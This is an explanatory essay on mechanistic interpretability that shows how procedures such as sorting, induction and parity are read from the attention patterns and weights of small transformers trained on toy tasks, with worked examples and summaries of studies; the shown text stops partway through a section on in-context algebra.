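# Reading learned algorithms from attention patterns in small transformers

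## What is an attention pattern, and what would it mean to read an algorithm from one?

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of symbols and makes predictions about it, usually which symbol comes next. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues proposed the design for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), and it is now the standard architecture for large language models. During training, an optimiser adjusts thousands or billions of numerical weights until the network's predictions fit the examples. Nobody specifies the procedure that the trained network follows, so anyone who wants to know it has to work it out afterwards.

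Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what algorithm a trained network has learned. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compare this to turning a compiled binary back into readable source code. Some researchers in the field study very small transformers trained on toy tasks, which are simple artificial tasks with a known correct answer, such as sorting a list. They often start with the attention pattern, a table of weights that shows, for one component of the network, how much each position in the sequence draws on each other position. The table can strongly suggest a procedure. In a sorting network, for example, the row for the number 5 may put most of its weight on the 8 that should come next. A reading is a further claim about which procedure the network carries out, inferred from its attention patterns, its weights or its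 activations (the values it computes on a particular input).

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer receives its input as tokens. In a language model, a token is a word or a piece of one; in a sorting network, it is a number or a marker such as SEP, which separates the unsorted list from the sorted one. The network stores a vector, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary, and begins by looking up the embedding of each input token. An embedding is the same wherever its token appears, so it doesn't indicate the token's position. The simplest way to include this information, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in *Speech and Language Processing*, is to add a second vector that depends only on the position.

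From then on each position has a running vector, the residual stream. Every later component computes something from this vector and adds the result back. Elhage and colleagues stress that at any depth the residual stream is just the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added, and that it does no processing of its own. Information stays there unless a later component cancels it.

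Attention heads and MLPs do the adding. Attention heads move information between positions, while MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, the feed-forward part of a layer) transform each position's vector separately. In the original design, an MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix, sets the negative entries to zero and multiplies by a second matrix. Jurafsky and Martin point out that attention is the only component that takes input from other positions. This is the main reason to care about attention patterns, since if the right answer at one position depends on a token somewhere else, some head must have carried the information across.

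After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at each position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the token with the highest logit is the network's top prediction. Most transformers also rescale the residual stream before each component reads it (layer normalisation), though some toy models leave this out.

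### One attention head, step by step

Take a single head and write xᵢ for the residual stream at position i. The head has four learned matrices. Three of them turn each xᵢ into a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The head then compares the query at position i with the key at every position j it may draw on:

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₖ

The dot product is large when the query and key point the same way, and dₖ is the number of entries in each. Vaswani and colleagues added the division because dot products tend to grow with dₖ, and they suspected that large scores push softmax into a region where training makes almost no progress. If the entries of q and k are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance dₖ.

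Softmax converts the scores in each row into positive weights that sum to 1:

A(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₘ exp(score(i, m))

The table A is the attention pattern. Finally the head takes a weighted sum of the values and passes it through its fourth matrix, W_O, which gives the vector that the head adds to the residual stream at position i:

output(i) = (Σⱼ A(i, j) vⱼ) W_O

Suppose a position can draw on three tokens, with scores 2, 0 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 9.39, gives weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If the values are the numbers 10, 20 and 30, the weighted sum is about 13.2. In a transformer the values are vectors, and the same arithmetic applies to each coordinate.

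The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 102, 100 and 100 would give the same weights. A finite score never produces a weight of exactly zero. For example, raising the top score from 2 to 4 increases its weight to 0.96 but still leaves the other two tokens with nearly 0.02 each. Because each row must sum to 1, a head still assigns weight to some tokens even when none of them has useful information.

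Language models normally apply a causal mask, which sets the score of every later position to minus infinity and therefore its attention weight to zero. Without the mask, a network being trained to predict the next token could attend to that token directly. A bidirectional transformer has no causal mask, so every position can attend to the whole input.

A layer usually contains several parallel heads. Vaswani and colleagues describe them as one operation that concatenates the heads' results and multiplies by a single large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is algebraically the same as letting each head work alone and add its own output to the residual stream, which justifies studying one head at a time. They also observe that where a head attends is separable from what it moves. Queries and keys determine where it attends and make up the QK circuit, while values and W_O determine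 what it moves and make up the OV circuit.

### What a heat map shows and what it leaves out

Researchers usually display one head's attention pattern on one input as a heat map, a square grid with a row for each position that receives information and a column for each position that supplies it. Darker cells mark larger weights. A causal mask blanks the half above the diagonal. A stripe just below the diagonal means each position attends to the one before it, while a dark column means many positions attend to the same place.

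Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the idea with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". In their schematic picture, the row for "it" is dark at "chicken" and "road", the two nouns the pronoun could stand for. A reader could easily conclude that the picture shows the network resolving the pronoun. Vaswani and colleagues had already suggested, when they introduced the transformer, that attention might make models more interpretable. Researchers later disputed at length whether a high attention weight explains an output.

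Part of the difficulty is that the heat map shows A but omits the values and W_O, which are also in the formula. If the values in the three-token example change from 10, 20 and 30 to 0, 20 and 30, the pattern stays the same, but the token with 79 per cent of the attention contributes nothing to the sum.

In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a one-layer transformer with two heads and no MLP to sort lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50. In one version, both heads ended up attending to much the same tokens. One head raised the logit of whatever number it attended to and the other lowered it, but someone looking only at their heat maps would think they did the same job.

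In a network with several layers, the column labels also become unreliable. An earlier head may have moved information from another word into the vector at the "road" position, and a later head that attends to "road" may be using that information rather than the word itself.

An attention pattern doesn't show the MLPs either, or the direct path, by which a token's embedding travels down the residual stream to the unembedding without passing through any head. Elhage and colleagues note that a transformer with no layers can still use this path to predict the next token from the current one. In larger models it seems to supply common word pairs, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

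How much this matters varies widely between networks. *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges* analyses a toy transformer that takes two integers from 0 to 112 and answers 0 or 1. The network is correct on 98.6 per cent of all possible inputs and barely uses attention. According to the analysis, it basically memorised which regions of the input grid get which answer. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, a 2024 paper, describes three 12-layer transformers with one head per layer, all solving the same retrieval task. In each, only four heads performed useful computation, but the other eight also produce heat maps.

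### Output, procedure and parts

The statement that a network "sorts by using its first head to find the next larger number" combines three claims: the network outputs sorted lists, it produces them by repeatedly finding the next larger number, and the first head carries out that procedure. Each claim needs its own evidence, because the network could sort by a different procedure, or follow this procedure using different parts.

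The distinction resembles neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between computational, algorithmic and implementational levels of analysis, which *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) recommends to machine-learning researchers. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), much of the confusion over whether different networks learn the same solution comes from comparisons that ignored the level of analysis.

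Even a claim about a model's outputs, such as that it sorts lists, may be only approximately true. In 2023 Qi and Zhong trained several one-layer, one-head sorters with about 15,000 parameters each. One of them, a bidirectional model for lists of up to ten digits with repeats allowed, scored 100 per cent in initial testing. Qi and Zhong then generated a million more lists and found two that it got wrong. Given a zero and seven nines, it returned a zero, a five and six nines.

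That network and a causal one from the same project also show that a model's output reveals little about its procedure. The causal model takes ten distinct numbers from 0 to 14 and writes them in sorted order, one at a time. At each step, its head attends to the numbers larger than the last one written, and generally attends more strongly to the smaller of these. Each attended number raises its own logit, so the smallest remaining number gets the highest logit.

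The bidirectional model computes every place in the sorted list independently. Count the places from 0. For place k and a candidate answer x, its logit behaves like

fₖ(x) = Σᵢ min(0, aᵢ − x) + (k + 0.5)x

where the aᵢ are the numbers in the list. As x increases, this function climbs at a rate of k + 0.5 minus the count of list members that x has already passed. It therefore peaks at the point where x passes member number k, which is the right answer. For the list 3, 10 and place 1, the slope is 1.5 up to 3, then 0.5 up to 10, then −0.5, and the peak is at 10. To compute the sum, the head spreads its attention almost evenly over the digits. Attention to a marker at the start of the sequence grows with k and supplies the last term.

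Both models take the digits 0 to 9 in scrambled order and output the same sorted list, but their attention heat maps look nothing alike. The causal model's pattern is selective and suggests the correct interpretation. The bidirectional model's pattern is mostly flat, so a researcher might well conclude that the head is idle, even though it is the only head in the network and does all the sorting.

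A plot of a head's attention pattern can't show whether the network's output depends on that head, so testing claims about the network's parts requires intervention. Ablation replaces a part's output with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, while the rest of the network runs as usual. If performance drops, the network was relying on that part.

Activation patching replaces an internal value with the one the model computes for a different input, such as the same list with one number changed. If the output shifts towards the answer for the other list, the patched value carries information about the number that changed.

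Papers define "ablation" and "patching" differently. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, treat zeroing and averaging as special cases of patching, while *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) counts patching as a kind of ablation. In practice, patching can be more precise because it can isolate a single difference between two inputs, whereas ablation disturbs all the information that part of the model was carrying.

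Urdshals and Urdshals ablated the suppressing head in the sorter whose two heads attend alike, replacing the head's output with its average. Accuracy did not change, but the loss, a measure of error that also reflects the network's confidence, rose slightly. So the suppressing head slightly increases the network's confidence in answers that the copying head already gets right. When they trained on lists with wider and more varied gaps between neighbouring numbers, the heads instead divided the vocabulary, each copying the numbers in its own ranges. With very uniform gaps, one head's weights shrank to almost nothing and the other sorted alone. The description "copy the smallest number larger than the current one" fits all of these networks, but an account of what the first head does would have to change each time.

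One could object that dividing the vocabulary is itself a change of procedure, and I don't think the levels settle it.

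## How is a procedure read from the weights of a one- or two-layer model?

A model's weights stay the same for every input, so a procedure read from them also predicts what the network will do on untested sequences, whereas a heat map records only what one head did on one input. Elhage and colleagues worked out how to read procedures from the weights of attention-only transformers, which have no MLPs. They multiply weight matrices together until the rows and columns of each product both correspond to tokens, which gives a table whose entries a person can look up.

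Dropping the MLPs is a drastic simplification. Researchers did it partly because they had made much less progress with MLPs than with attention, but it also makes the algebra easy. Apart from layer normalisation, the only nonlinear step left is the softmax inside each head. If a researcher runs the model once, records every attention pattern and then holds those patterns fixed, the logits become a linear function of the input tokens, which can be split into a sum of separate terms.

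### From weights to tables

Write W_E for the embedding matrix, which has one row per token, and W_U for the unembedding matrix. In a one-layer model, the residual stream at position i ends up holding the embedding of the token there, tᵢ, plus the output of every head. Unembedding that sum gives

logits(i) = D[tᵢ] + Σₕ Σⱼ Aₕ(i, j) OVₕ[tⱼ]

where D = W_E W_U and OVₕ = W_E W_V W_O W_U, using head h's own value and output matrices. The square brackets pick out one token's row. Each term traces a path from an input token to the logits, either directly or through one head, and Elhage and colleagues call the step path expansion.

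D and OVₕ both have a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry of D in row t and column u is the amount that the current token t adds to the logit of u through the direct path. This path can supply only pair statistics, meaning how often u follows t. The matching entry of OVₕ is the amount that head h adds to the logit of u when it puts all its attention on t. If its attention weight on t is 0.3, the head adds 0.3 times that amount.

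The attention patterns come from another table:

QKₕ = W_E W_Q W_Kᵀ W_Eᵀ / √dₖ

Each row of this matrix is for a destination token, the one attending, and each column is for a source token, the one it might attend to. Each entry is the score that goes into the softmax. Entries are comparable only within a row, because softmax depends on the differences between the scores in that row. A score of 5 in the row for "the" may correspond to less attention than a score of 3 in the row for "of", and there is no obviously right way to put the rows on one scale.

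These tables leave out position and layer normalisation. The models in the study add position vectors only when they compute queries and keys, so position can affect where a head attends but not what information it moves. A few heads in the one-layer models are mostly positional, such as one that attends to the current or previous token. Most of layer normalisation folds into the neighbouring matrices, leaving one scaling factor per position. This factor varies with the input and changes the relative strength of the paths.

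### What one layer can do, and an error built into it

Together, a head's QK and OV tables give a set of rules of the form "if the current token is b and token a appeared earlier, adjust the logit of token c." Elhage and colleagues call these skip-trigrams. In one they found, the source is "Israel", the current token is "K" and the output is "nes", as in Knesset, Israel's parliament.

Most of the heads examined use much of their capacity for copying. The OV table raises the logit of whatever token the head attends to, and the QK table gives higher attention scores to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next. Some of the rules depend on how the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits words. For example, it may store " Ralph" with a leading space as one token but split "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". Some heads partly specialise in this case. At "R", they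 attend back to " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph".

A single head can't store an arbitrary table of three-token rules, however. The QK table links the source to the current token and the OV table links the source to the output, but neither links the current token to the output. Suppose a head has to learn both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Let it put 0.5 of its attention on "keep" when the current token is "in", and 0.4 when it is "at". Let attending to "keep" add 4 to the logit of "mind" and 3 to the logit of "bay". The head's contributions are then:

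| | mind | bay |
|---|---|---|
| keep … in | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| keep … at | 1.6 | 1.2 |

"Keep in bay" gets a bigger boost than "keep at bay". Changing the numbers can shrink the unwanted entries, but a head that raises both correct phrases must also raise both wrong ones. Two heads could avoid this, with one attending to "keep" only from "in" and the other only from "at", but that requires an extra head. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in their trained models and suspect the trade-off is worthwhile overall, though they didn't measure its effect on loss.

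I find this the most convincing part of the one-layer analysis, because it explains a mistake that would look arbitrary if we saw only the model's outputs. The model as a whole is still hard to grasp. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. Even a zero entry can mislead, since a head may ignore a token only because another head already handles it. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding to looking at the weights of a giant linear regression, where nothing is mysterious but there is far too much to keep in mind.

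### A score for copying

Nobody can read 2.5 billion entries, so it helps to have a number that summarises a table. Elhage and colleagues use eigenvalues to detect copying. An eigenvector of a table is a weighted combination of tokens that the table maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue λ is the multiple. A positive eigenvalue therefore means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits. The copying score is

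Σ λ / Σ |λ|

The score runs from −1 to 1. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel in the numerator. A random table has about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, so it scores near 0. The calculation takes little compute despite the size of the table, because a head with 64-dimensional values has at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues, and a 64 × 64 matrix is enough to find them.

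Take a vocabulary of two tokens, with a row for the token attended to and a column for the logit affected:

| Table | Eigenvalues | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), (1, 3) | 4 and 2 | 1 |
| (1, 3), (3, 1) | 4 and −2 | 0.33 |
| (4, 3), (−2, −1) | 2 and 1 | 1 |

In the top table, each token mainly raises its own logit, while in the middle one, each mainly raises the other's. The bottom table gets a perfect score even though attending to the second token lowers that token's own logit by 1. This can happen because the table's eigenvectors aren't at right angles to each other.

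So a high score means something like copying on average. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model copy significantly, which matches what Elhage and colleagues saw when they inspected the tables. They also considered measuring copying by the diagonal of the table, or by how often a token raises its own logit more than any other. None of these measures captures every case. In slightly larger models, they saw heads that carry over a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which is a kind of copying, though not of individual tokens.

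### Composition between layers

A head in the second layer reads a residual stream that already contains the first layer's output. That output can feed into the head's query (Q-composition), key (K-composition) or value (V-composition). Q- and K-composition change where the head attends, while V-composition changes what information it moves.

To see how this enters the attention scores, write eᵢ for the embedding at position i and fᵢ for what one first-layer head added there. With M = W_Q W_Kᵀ for the later head, its score before scaling is

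(eᵢ + fᵢ) M (eⱼ + fⱼ)ᵀ = eᵢMeⱼᵀ + eᵢMfⱼᵀ + fᵢMeⱼᵀ + fᵢMfⱼᵀ

The term eᵢMeⱼᵀ compares the two tokens themselves, as in a one-layer model. K-composition supplies eᵢMfⱼᵀ, Q-composition supplies fᵢMeⱼᵀ, and fᵢMfⱼᵀ needs both.

In V-composition, a later head moves information that an earlier head has already moved. If one head moves information from position 3 to position 4 and a later head moves it to position 5, the pair acts like one extra head whose attention pattern is the product of the two patterns. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. To test whether such pairs mattered in a two-layer model, they froze the attention patterns and ran the model repeatedly, controlling how many heads any path to the output could pass through. Allowing paths through two heads improved the loss very little. Most of the heads' contribution came from second-layer heads acting alone.

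They also measured how strongly each pair of heads composes, by multiplying the two heads' matrices and comparing the size of the product with the sizes of the factors. The published diagram showed only K-composition, from a single first-layer head that mostly attends to the previous token. A bug in their software had distorted this diagram, and the version corrected later still shows that K-composition, but two of the second-layer heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The circuit below is therefore a minimal version of what the trained model does.

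### The induction head on A B C A

An induction head continues a repeated sequence. Given A B C A, it should predict B, because B followed A the last time. The construction here follows the two steps in *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), with made-up weights to keep the arithmetic short. The sequence begins with a START token, as in the models of Elhage and colleagues.

The first-layer head attends to the previous position, regardless of which token is there. It copies that token into a separate part of the residual stream, so each position stores its own token and the one before it. START has nothing before it, so it attends to itself.

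| Position | Own token | Attends to | Predecessor stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | START | position 0 | START |
| 1 | A | position 0 | START |
| 2 | B | position 1 | A |
| 3 | C | position 2 | B |
| 4 | A | position 3 | C |

Without START, the first A would attend to itself and store A as its own predecessor, which would cause a false match in the next step.

The second-layer head builds its query from a position's own token and its keys from the predecessor stored at each position. Suppose a match scores 4 and anything else scores 0. At position 4 the query is A, and only position 2 stores A as its predecessor. The exponentials of the scores are 54.6 for position 2 and 1 for each of the other four positions, so the attention weight is 54.6/58.6 ≈ 0.93 on position 2 and 1/58.6 ≈ 0.02 on each of the others.

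| Source position | Own token | Key | Score | Attention from position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | START | START | 0 | 0.017 |
| 1 | A | START | 0 | 0.017 |
| 2 | B | A | 4 | 0.932 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.017 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.017 |

This is K-composition, in which the query comes from the token itself and the key comes from the earlier head's output. The head attends to B because A precedes it, regardless of B's own embedding.

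The OV circuit then copies the attended tokens. Suppose full attention to A, B or C adds 5 to that token's logit, and attention to START adds nothing. The logit for A, B or C is then 5 times the total attention on that token, which for A is the sum over the two positions where it appears.

| Output | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| START | 0 | 0.9% |
| A | 0.17 | 1.1% |
| B | 4.66 | 97.0% |
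| C | 0.09 | 1.0% |

The same weights work for any tokens, since the matching step only checks whether two tokens are equal. A skip-trigram head, by contrast, needs a learned association between particular tokens. Elhage and colleagues used this difference to test their two-layer model on a random sequence of tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow which is useless on such a sequence, but the heads still attended to the right positions.

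They then checked the weights. If the account is right, the QK circuit (taken through the previous-token head) should match equal tokens and the OV circuit should copy them, so both should have mostly positive eigenvalues. This was true of every induction head. The result adds some evidence even though they had picked out these heads by their strong K-composition, because strong K-composition could just as well have come with negative eigenvalues and isn't evidence about the OV circuit.

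### A different procedure with the same heat map

A two-layer model can get from the last A to B in another way, which readers build by hand in exercises that the Transformer Circuits Thread published to accompany the framework. The first-layer head attends from the last A to the earlier A and copies its position, 1. The second-layer head adds one to that position and attends to position 2. If sines and cosines encode position, adding one is a fixed rotation, which a weight matrix can perform.

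This version uses Q-composition, because the earlier head supplies the query. Its second-layer heat map can be identical to the one above, with nearly all the attention on B. A researcher who saw only that map couldn't tell which procedure the network had learned. The first-layer map would help, and so would splitting the second-layer score into its four terms. The models that Elhage and colleagues trained can't copy positions this way, because position never enters their values.

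Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, split the score in the same way for a type of network where the standard account can't apply. They trained small attention-only diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens using the text on both sides. A masked position contains only a generic mask token, so its own embedding has no information about what to match. The query has to come from neighbouring tokens that an earlier head has copied in. If the model matches the left neighbour of the mask with the left neighbour of the earlier copy, the dominant term should be fᵢMfⱼᵀ, in which the first-layer head supplies the input to both the query and the key.

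That is what they found in all six models they took apart. The expected term contributed between 2.7 and 8.3 to the attention score, and no other term reached 2.4. Some heads matched left neighbours and others matched right neighbours. Ablating the main previous-token head cost between 2.1 and 3.3 nats of an induction score that ran from 3.5 to 4.7. (The score is the gain in the log probability of the correct token when the sequence repeats.)

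The copying half was less exact. On a sample of 26 tokens, the OV table of one induction head had a clear diagonal, but over the full vocabulary, the copied token got the highest logit for only about one source token in five. Each model had four or five induction heads, so no single head had to do all the copying. Still, "copies the token it attends to" describes that head less accurately than it describes the hand-built one.

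### Why one layer is not enough

In the worked example, position 2 has to store its predecessor before the query from the final A can match it. A one-layer model has no earlier layer to do this. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that, for a one-layer model to solve the task on a sequence of n tokens, the number of heads times the embedding dimension times the bits of numerical precision must grow at least in proportion to n. With two layers, the number of heads and the embedding dimension can stay constant, and the precision only has to grow with the logarithm of n.

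In the proof, Alice holds a list of k bits, and Bob wants to know one of them without telling her which. They write a sequence with a marker before each bit. The marker before Bob's bit is a question mark, all the other markers are 0, and the sequence ends with another question mark. A network that performs induction must output Bob's bit at the end.

In a one-layer model, each position's contribution to the final weighted average depends only on its own token and its place in the sequence. Alice can therefore summarize all her positions as one average vector and one total weight per head, and send these to Bob, who adds the markers and finishes the calculation. Bob must be able to recover any of the k bits from the message, so it must contain at least k bits. A small network produces a short message, so it can't do the task on long sequences.

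In practice, one-layer models fail at induction even when they are large enough that the theorem doesn't rule it out. Catruna and Radoi trained ordinary and diffusion models with one layer, and their induction scores stayed near zero, while two-layer models became good at induction after roughly 8,000 to 24,000 training steps. Their models had 16 heads and 512 dimensions for sequences of 512 tokens, which comfortably satisfies the theorem's bound. The failure must have another cause, perhaps that training doesn't find whatever solution a one-layer model of that size might have.

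In a two-layer model with MLPs, multiplying two heads' matrices together, as one would for an attention-only model, can miss a path that runs through an MLP. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traced the induction circuit in a small trained model of this kind. The attention patterns looked familiar, with one head attending to the previous token and a later head attending to whatever had followed earlier occurrences of the current token. But the later head's queries and keys depended on the output of the first MLP, which sits between the two heads.

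### Both halves have to work

The A B C A example also shows what happens when one half of the circuit is missing. Without the first-layer head, there are no predecessors to match, so all five scores at position 4 are 0 and each position gets a weight of 0.2. The OV circuit still copies correctly, but because A appears twice, the model predicts A with a probability of 53 per cent and B with only 20 per cent. With the first-layer head restored and the OV table set to zero, the heat map is correct but all four outputs are equally likely.

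*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) gives some evidence on this from trained language models. Its method looks for the training examples that promote a particular behaviour in a head. For induction heads, scoring only the attention pattern worked less well than scoring the whole head, including what it writes.

An OV circuit can also look as if it implements a rule that the head never carries out. In 2026 Ameya Panchal trained a small character-level transformer on texts by Nietzsche and searched it for copying heads. The model has six layers of four heads each, with MLPs. One head in the last layer had a copying score of 0.615, and the next highest score was 0.35. Its OV table looks very much like a rule for completing brackets, since attending to an opening bracket raises the logit of a closing bracket, and attending to a closing bracket lowers the logit of an opening one.

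The rule would work only if the QK circuit attended to brackets that are still open. Panchal tried test sentences and found that the head favoured the most recent bracket. In "A (B (C) D", the outer bracket still needs closing, but the head gave more attention to the inner one, which is already closed. On other text, it attended to the character that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, as an induction head would. A high copying value for quotation marks had also suggested a rule for quotations, which failed in the same way.

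This is one person's study of one model, using a handful of handwritten prompts. Panchal points out that the checks were only observations of attention patterns and that the conclusions might not survive stronger tests. A last-layer head also reads earlier layers' output from the residual stream, so a table computed from the embeddings alone covers only part of what the head does. Still, the attention patterns are enough to show that the OV table alone was a poor guide to the head's behaviour.

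### Choosing which position to copy from

An ordinary induction head follows a fixed rule: find the current token's last occurrence and copy what came next. D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Selective Induction Heads*, designed a task in which the model has to work out the rule from the sequence. Each token depends on just one earlier token, a fixed number of steps back. This number, the lag, is the same throughout a sequence but varies between sequences, and the model isn't told what it is. The table of transition probabilities never changes, so the model can learn it during training. (A sequence with lag 2 amounts to two Markov chains with alternating tokens, hence the name interleaved Markov chains.)

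They worked out by hand how a three-layer attention-only transformer could solve this. Suppose there are only two tokens, X and Y, each of which switches to the other with probability 0.9, and the lag is either 1 or 2. Suppose also that the current position holds Y, with X one step back and Y two steps back. If the lag is 1, the transition was X to Y, which has probability 0.9. If the lag is 2, the transition was Y to Y, which has probability 0.1.

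The first-layer head attends only to the positions at the candidate lags and scores each by the logarithm of its transition probability. Softmax undoes the logarithm and makes the weights sum to 1, so the head puts 0.9 of its attention one step back and 0.1 two steps back, and these weights are the evidence about the lag. Each position has its own slot in the residual stream, so attending to the two positions writes 0.9 and 0.1 into their slots, where later layers can use them.

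The second layer averages this evidence over the whole sequence. Each head attends to every Kth position, where K is the number of possible lags, and K heads with different offsets together cover the sequence. Adding up neighbouring positions would mix the lags, because position 10's evidence for lag 1 and position 11's evidence for lag 2 are both in slot 9. In the X and Y example, a long sequence with lag 1 gives averages of about 0.79 for lag 1 and 0.21 for lag 2.

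The third layer selects the lag. At the last position, the head scores the tokens one and two steps before the token to be predicted, each by the average for its lag. The construction multiplies the averages by 100, so a gap of 0.58 between them becomes a gap of 58 between the scores, and nearly all the attention goes to the token with the higher score. The head copies that token, and the output layer looks up its row in the transition table.

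D'Angelo and colleagues then trained three-layer transformers from scratch on sequences of 128 tokens drawn from an alphabet of five. When the second layer had as many heads as the construction requires, the trained models did as well as the hand-built one, which matched the method of choosing the most likely lag. The researchers proved that the correct lag gets the highest average in special cases, including two lags, and confirmed it by simulation in other cases. The first- and third-layer attention maps were nearly identical to those of the construction. The second-layer maps had similar diagonal stripes but weren't the same, probably because there are many ways to divide up the averaging.

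Two-layer models failed with every combination of heads tested, and going beyond three layers brought no improvement. This is consistent with *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025), which proves that two-layer transformers can represent induction heads that match any fixed number of preceding tokens. A two-layer model could in principle solve the lag task that way, by counting what follows each combination of recent tokens. But with five possible tokens and lags of up to 3, it would have to count 625 different four-token sequences in a context of only 128 tokens. The three-layer procedure needs far less data because it already has the transition table and only has to identify the lag.

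The match was less complete when the second layer had fewer heads than there were lags. The construction then has to discard some of its evidence, and with a single head the trained models outperformed it. D'Angelo and colleagues could not work out how the second layer combined the evidence. The attention maps still showed the same three stages in the same order, so anyone comparing only the maps would have concluded that these models had also learned the hand-built procedure.

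## Which procedures have been found in models trained on toy tasks?

A hand-built solution like the one for the lag task specifies where each head should attend, so researchers know what to look for in a trained network. *Iteration Head* (Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to step-by-step reasoning, in which a network writes out intermediate results before its final answer. Other groups have started from a trained network and inferred a procedure from it, relying on attention patterns to varying degrees.

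### Iteration heads

One of the tasks is parity. The network reads a list of 0s and 1s, followed by an end marker. For each digit, it then writes 1 if the list up to and including that digit has an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. For the list 1, 0, 1, 1 it should write 1, 1, 0, 1. Each output depends only on the previous output and the next digit in the list. If the list has n digits, the network has to fetch that next digit from n places back, and n ranges from 1 to 32.

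The hand-built solution needs two layers with one head each. The four digits occupy positions 1 to 4, the end marker occupies position 5, and the first two results occupy positions 6 and 7. To write the third result from position 7, the first head attends to the end marker and copies its position, 5. The first MLP computes 7 − 5 + 1 = 3. The second head attends to position 3 and copies the digit there, 1. The second MLP combines this digit with the latest result, also 1, to give 0.

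Cabannes and colleagues trained transformers of this shape, with 128-dimensional embeddings, and the attention maps showed the expected pattern. In the first layer, every position after the end marker attended to the marker. In the second, each attended to the digit it needed next. For a given list length, the maps hardly changed when the digits did. Accuracy stayed perfect when the researchers blocked every attention link except these. Blocking the links to the end marker, or the second head's links to the needed digit, brought performance close to random.

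They also tested whether attention only fetches the next digit. If so, a network that has learned to copy its input should need only a new second MLP to compute parity. Retraining that MLP alone gave 100 per cent accuracy in under 20 passes through the parity data.

The evidence for the subtraction in the first MLP is less direct. In networks with smaller embeddings, the first head still attended to the end marker but the second often failed to attend to the right digit, as one would expect if the subtraction needs enough embedding dimensions. Some of these networks avoided the problem by using the first head to store each digit's predecessor beside it, so the second head only had to attend to every other position. One-layer networks, which can't implement this two-layer procedure, also learned to write correct parity steps.

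### Composing functions by position

*Circuit explained* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2026) analyses a network that also relies mostly on position. In its task, some symbols stand for colours and others for functions. Suppose the prompt defines A = red, B = blue and D = pink, and gives one example of a function S, "B S D = pink blue pink". The example shows that S outputs its second argument, then its first, then its second again, so the answer to "A S B" should be "blue red blue". The definitions change from prompt to prompt, so the network has to get them from the text.

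The model has an encoder, which processes the whole prompt, and a decoder, which writes the answer one colour at a time and can attend to the encoder's output. Each has two layers, with eight attention heads per layer. The model answered 94 per cent of 2,000 new problems correctly.

Tang and colleagues describe a procedure that labels colours with positions and then matches the labels:

1. In the example, "pink" attends to D and to S, and picks up the information that its symbol is third in "B S D". In the same way, "blue" picks up "first".
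2. In the question, B is third. The copy of B in "B = blue" picks this up from the question, and the word "blue" beside it then picks it up from B. "Red" gets the label "first" through A.
3. To write the first colour, one decoder head attends to the first colour in the example's answer, "pink", and retrieves the label "third". The output head attends to the colour that has the label "third" in the question, which is "blue", and copies it.

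Step 3 then repeats with the example's second and third colours, giving red and blue.

The researchers found the heads by working backwards, first identifying the decoder head that contributed most to the correct logits. For the first three colours of the answer, the token this head attended to most was the next colour more than 90 per cent of the time. They then ablated encoder heads to find which supplied the queries and keys behind that attention pattern. The vectors these heads passed on formed clear clusters by position label.

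If the model follows the proposed procedure, exchanging the position labels of A and B on the way to the output head's keys should make the head attend to "blue" where it would have attended to "red". Tang and colleagues made that exchange while holding the queries fixed, and the attention moved as predicted. Random shuffles of the labels had no such effect. The answers changed less completely than the attention did, with accuracy falling from 94 to 76 per cent. Two other decoder heads do similar work to the output head, and removing any single head from the model made little difference.

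The circuit therefore explains the output head's attention better than the whole model's answers. The analysis also leaves out the MLPs, based on earlier findings about induction. A larger model with three layers in each half contained a similar set of heads. Moving the function symbol from the middle to the front, as in "S A B", reduced the original model's performance to chance, so its procedure is much narrower than "composes functions" suggests.

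### Algebra with symbols that change meaning

Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (*In-Context Algebra*, 2025) also trained a network on symbols with no fixed meaning, but found that it combines several procedures. Each training sequence lists up to 200 facts such as "ab = c" about one or more groups. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third, such as adding hours on a clock. The network has to complete the last fact from the ones before it. The letters get new meanings in every sequence, whereas in the better-known modular-addition networks each token always stands for the same number.

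The main model has four layers of eight heads. Several procedures could often give the same answer, so ordinary sequences wouldn't show which one the model used. Todd and colleagues wrote five candidate procedures as short programs and built test sequences for each. With 50 facts in the prompt, the model's accuracy was at least 97 per cent on four of the five sets and 60 per cent on the fifth, which tested chaining facts together through associativity.

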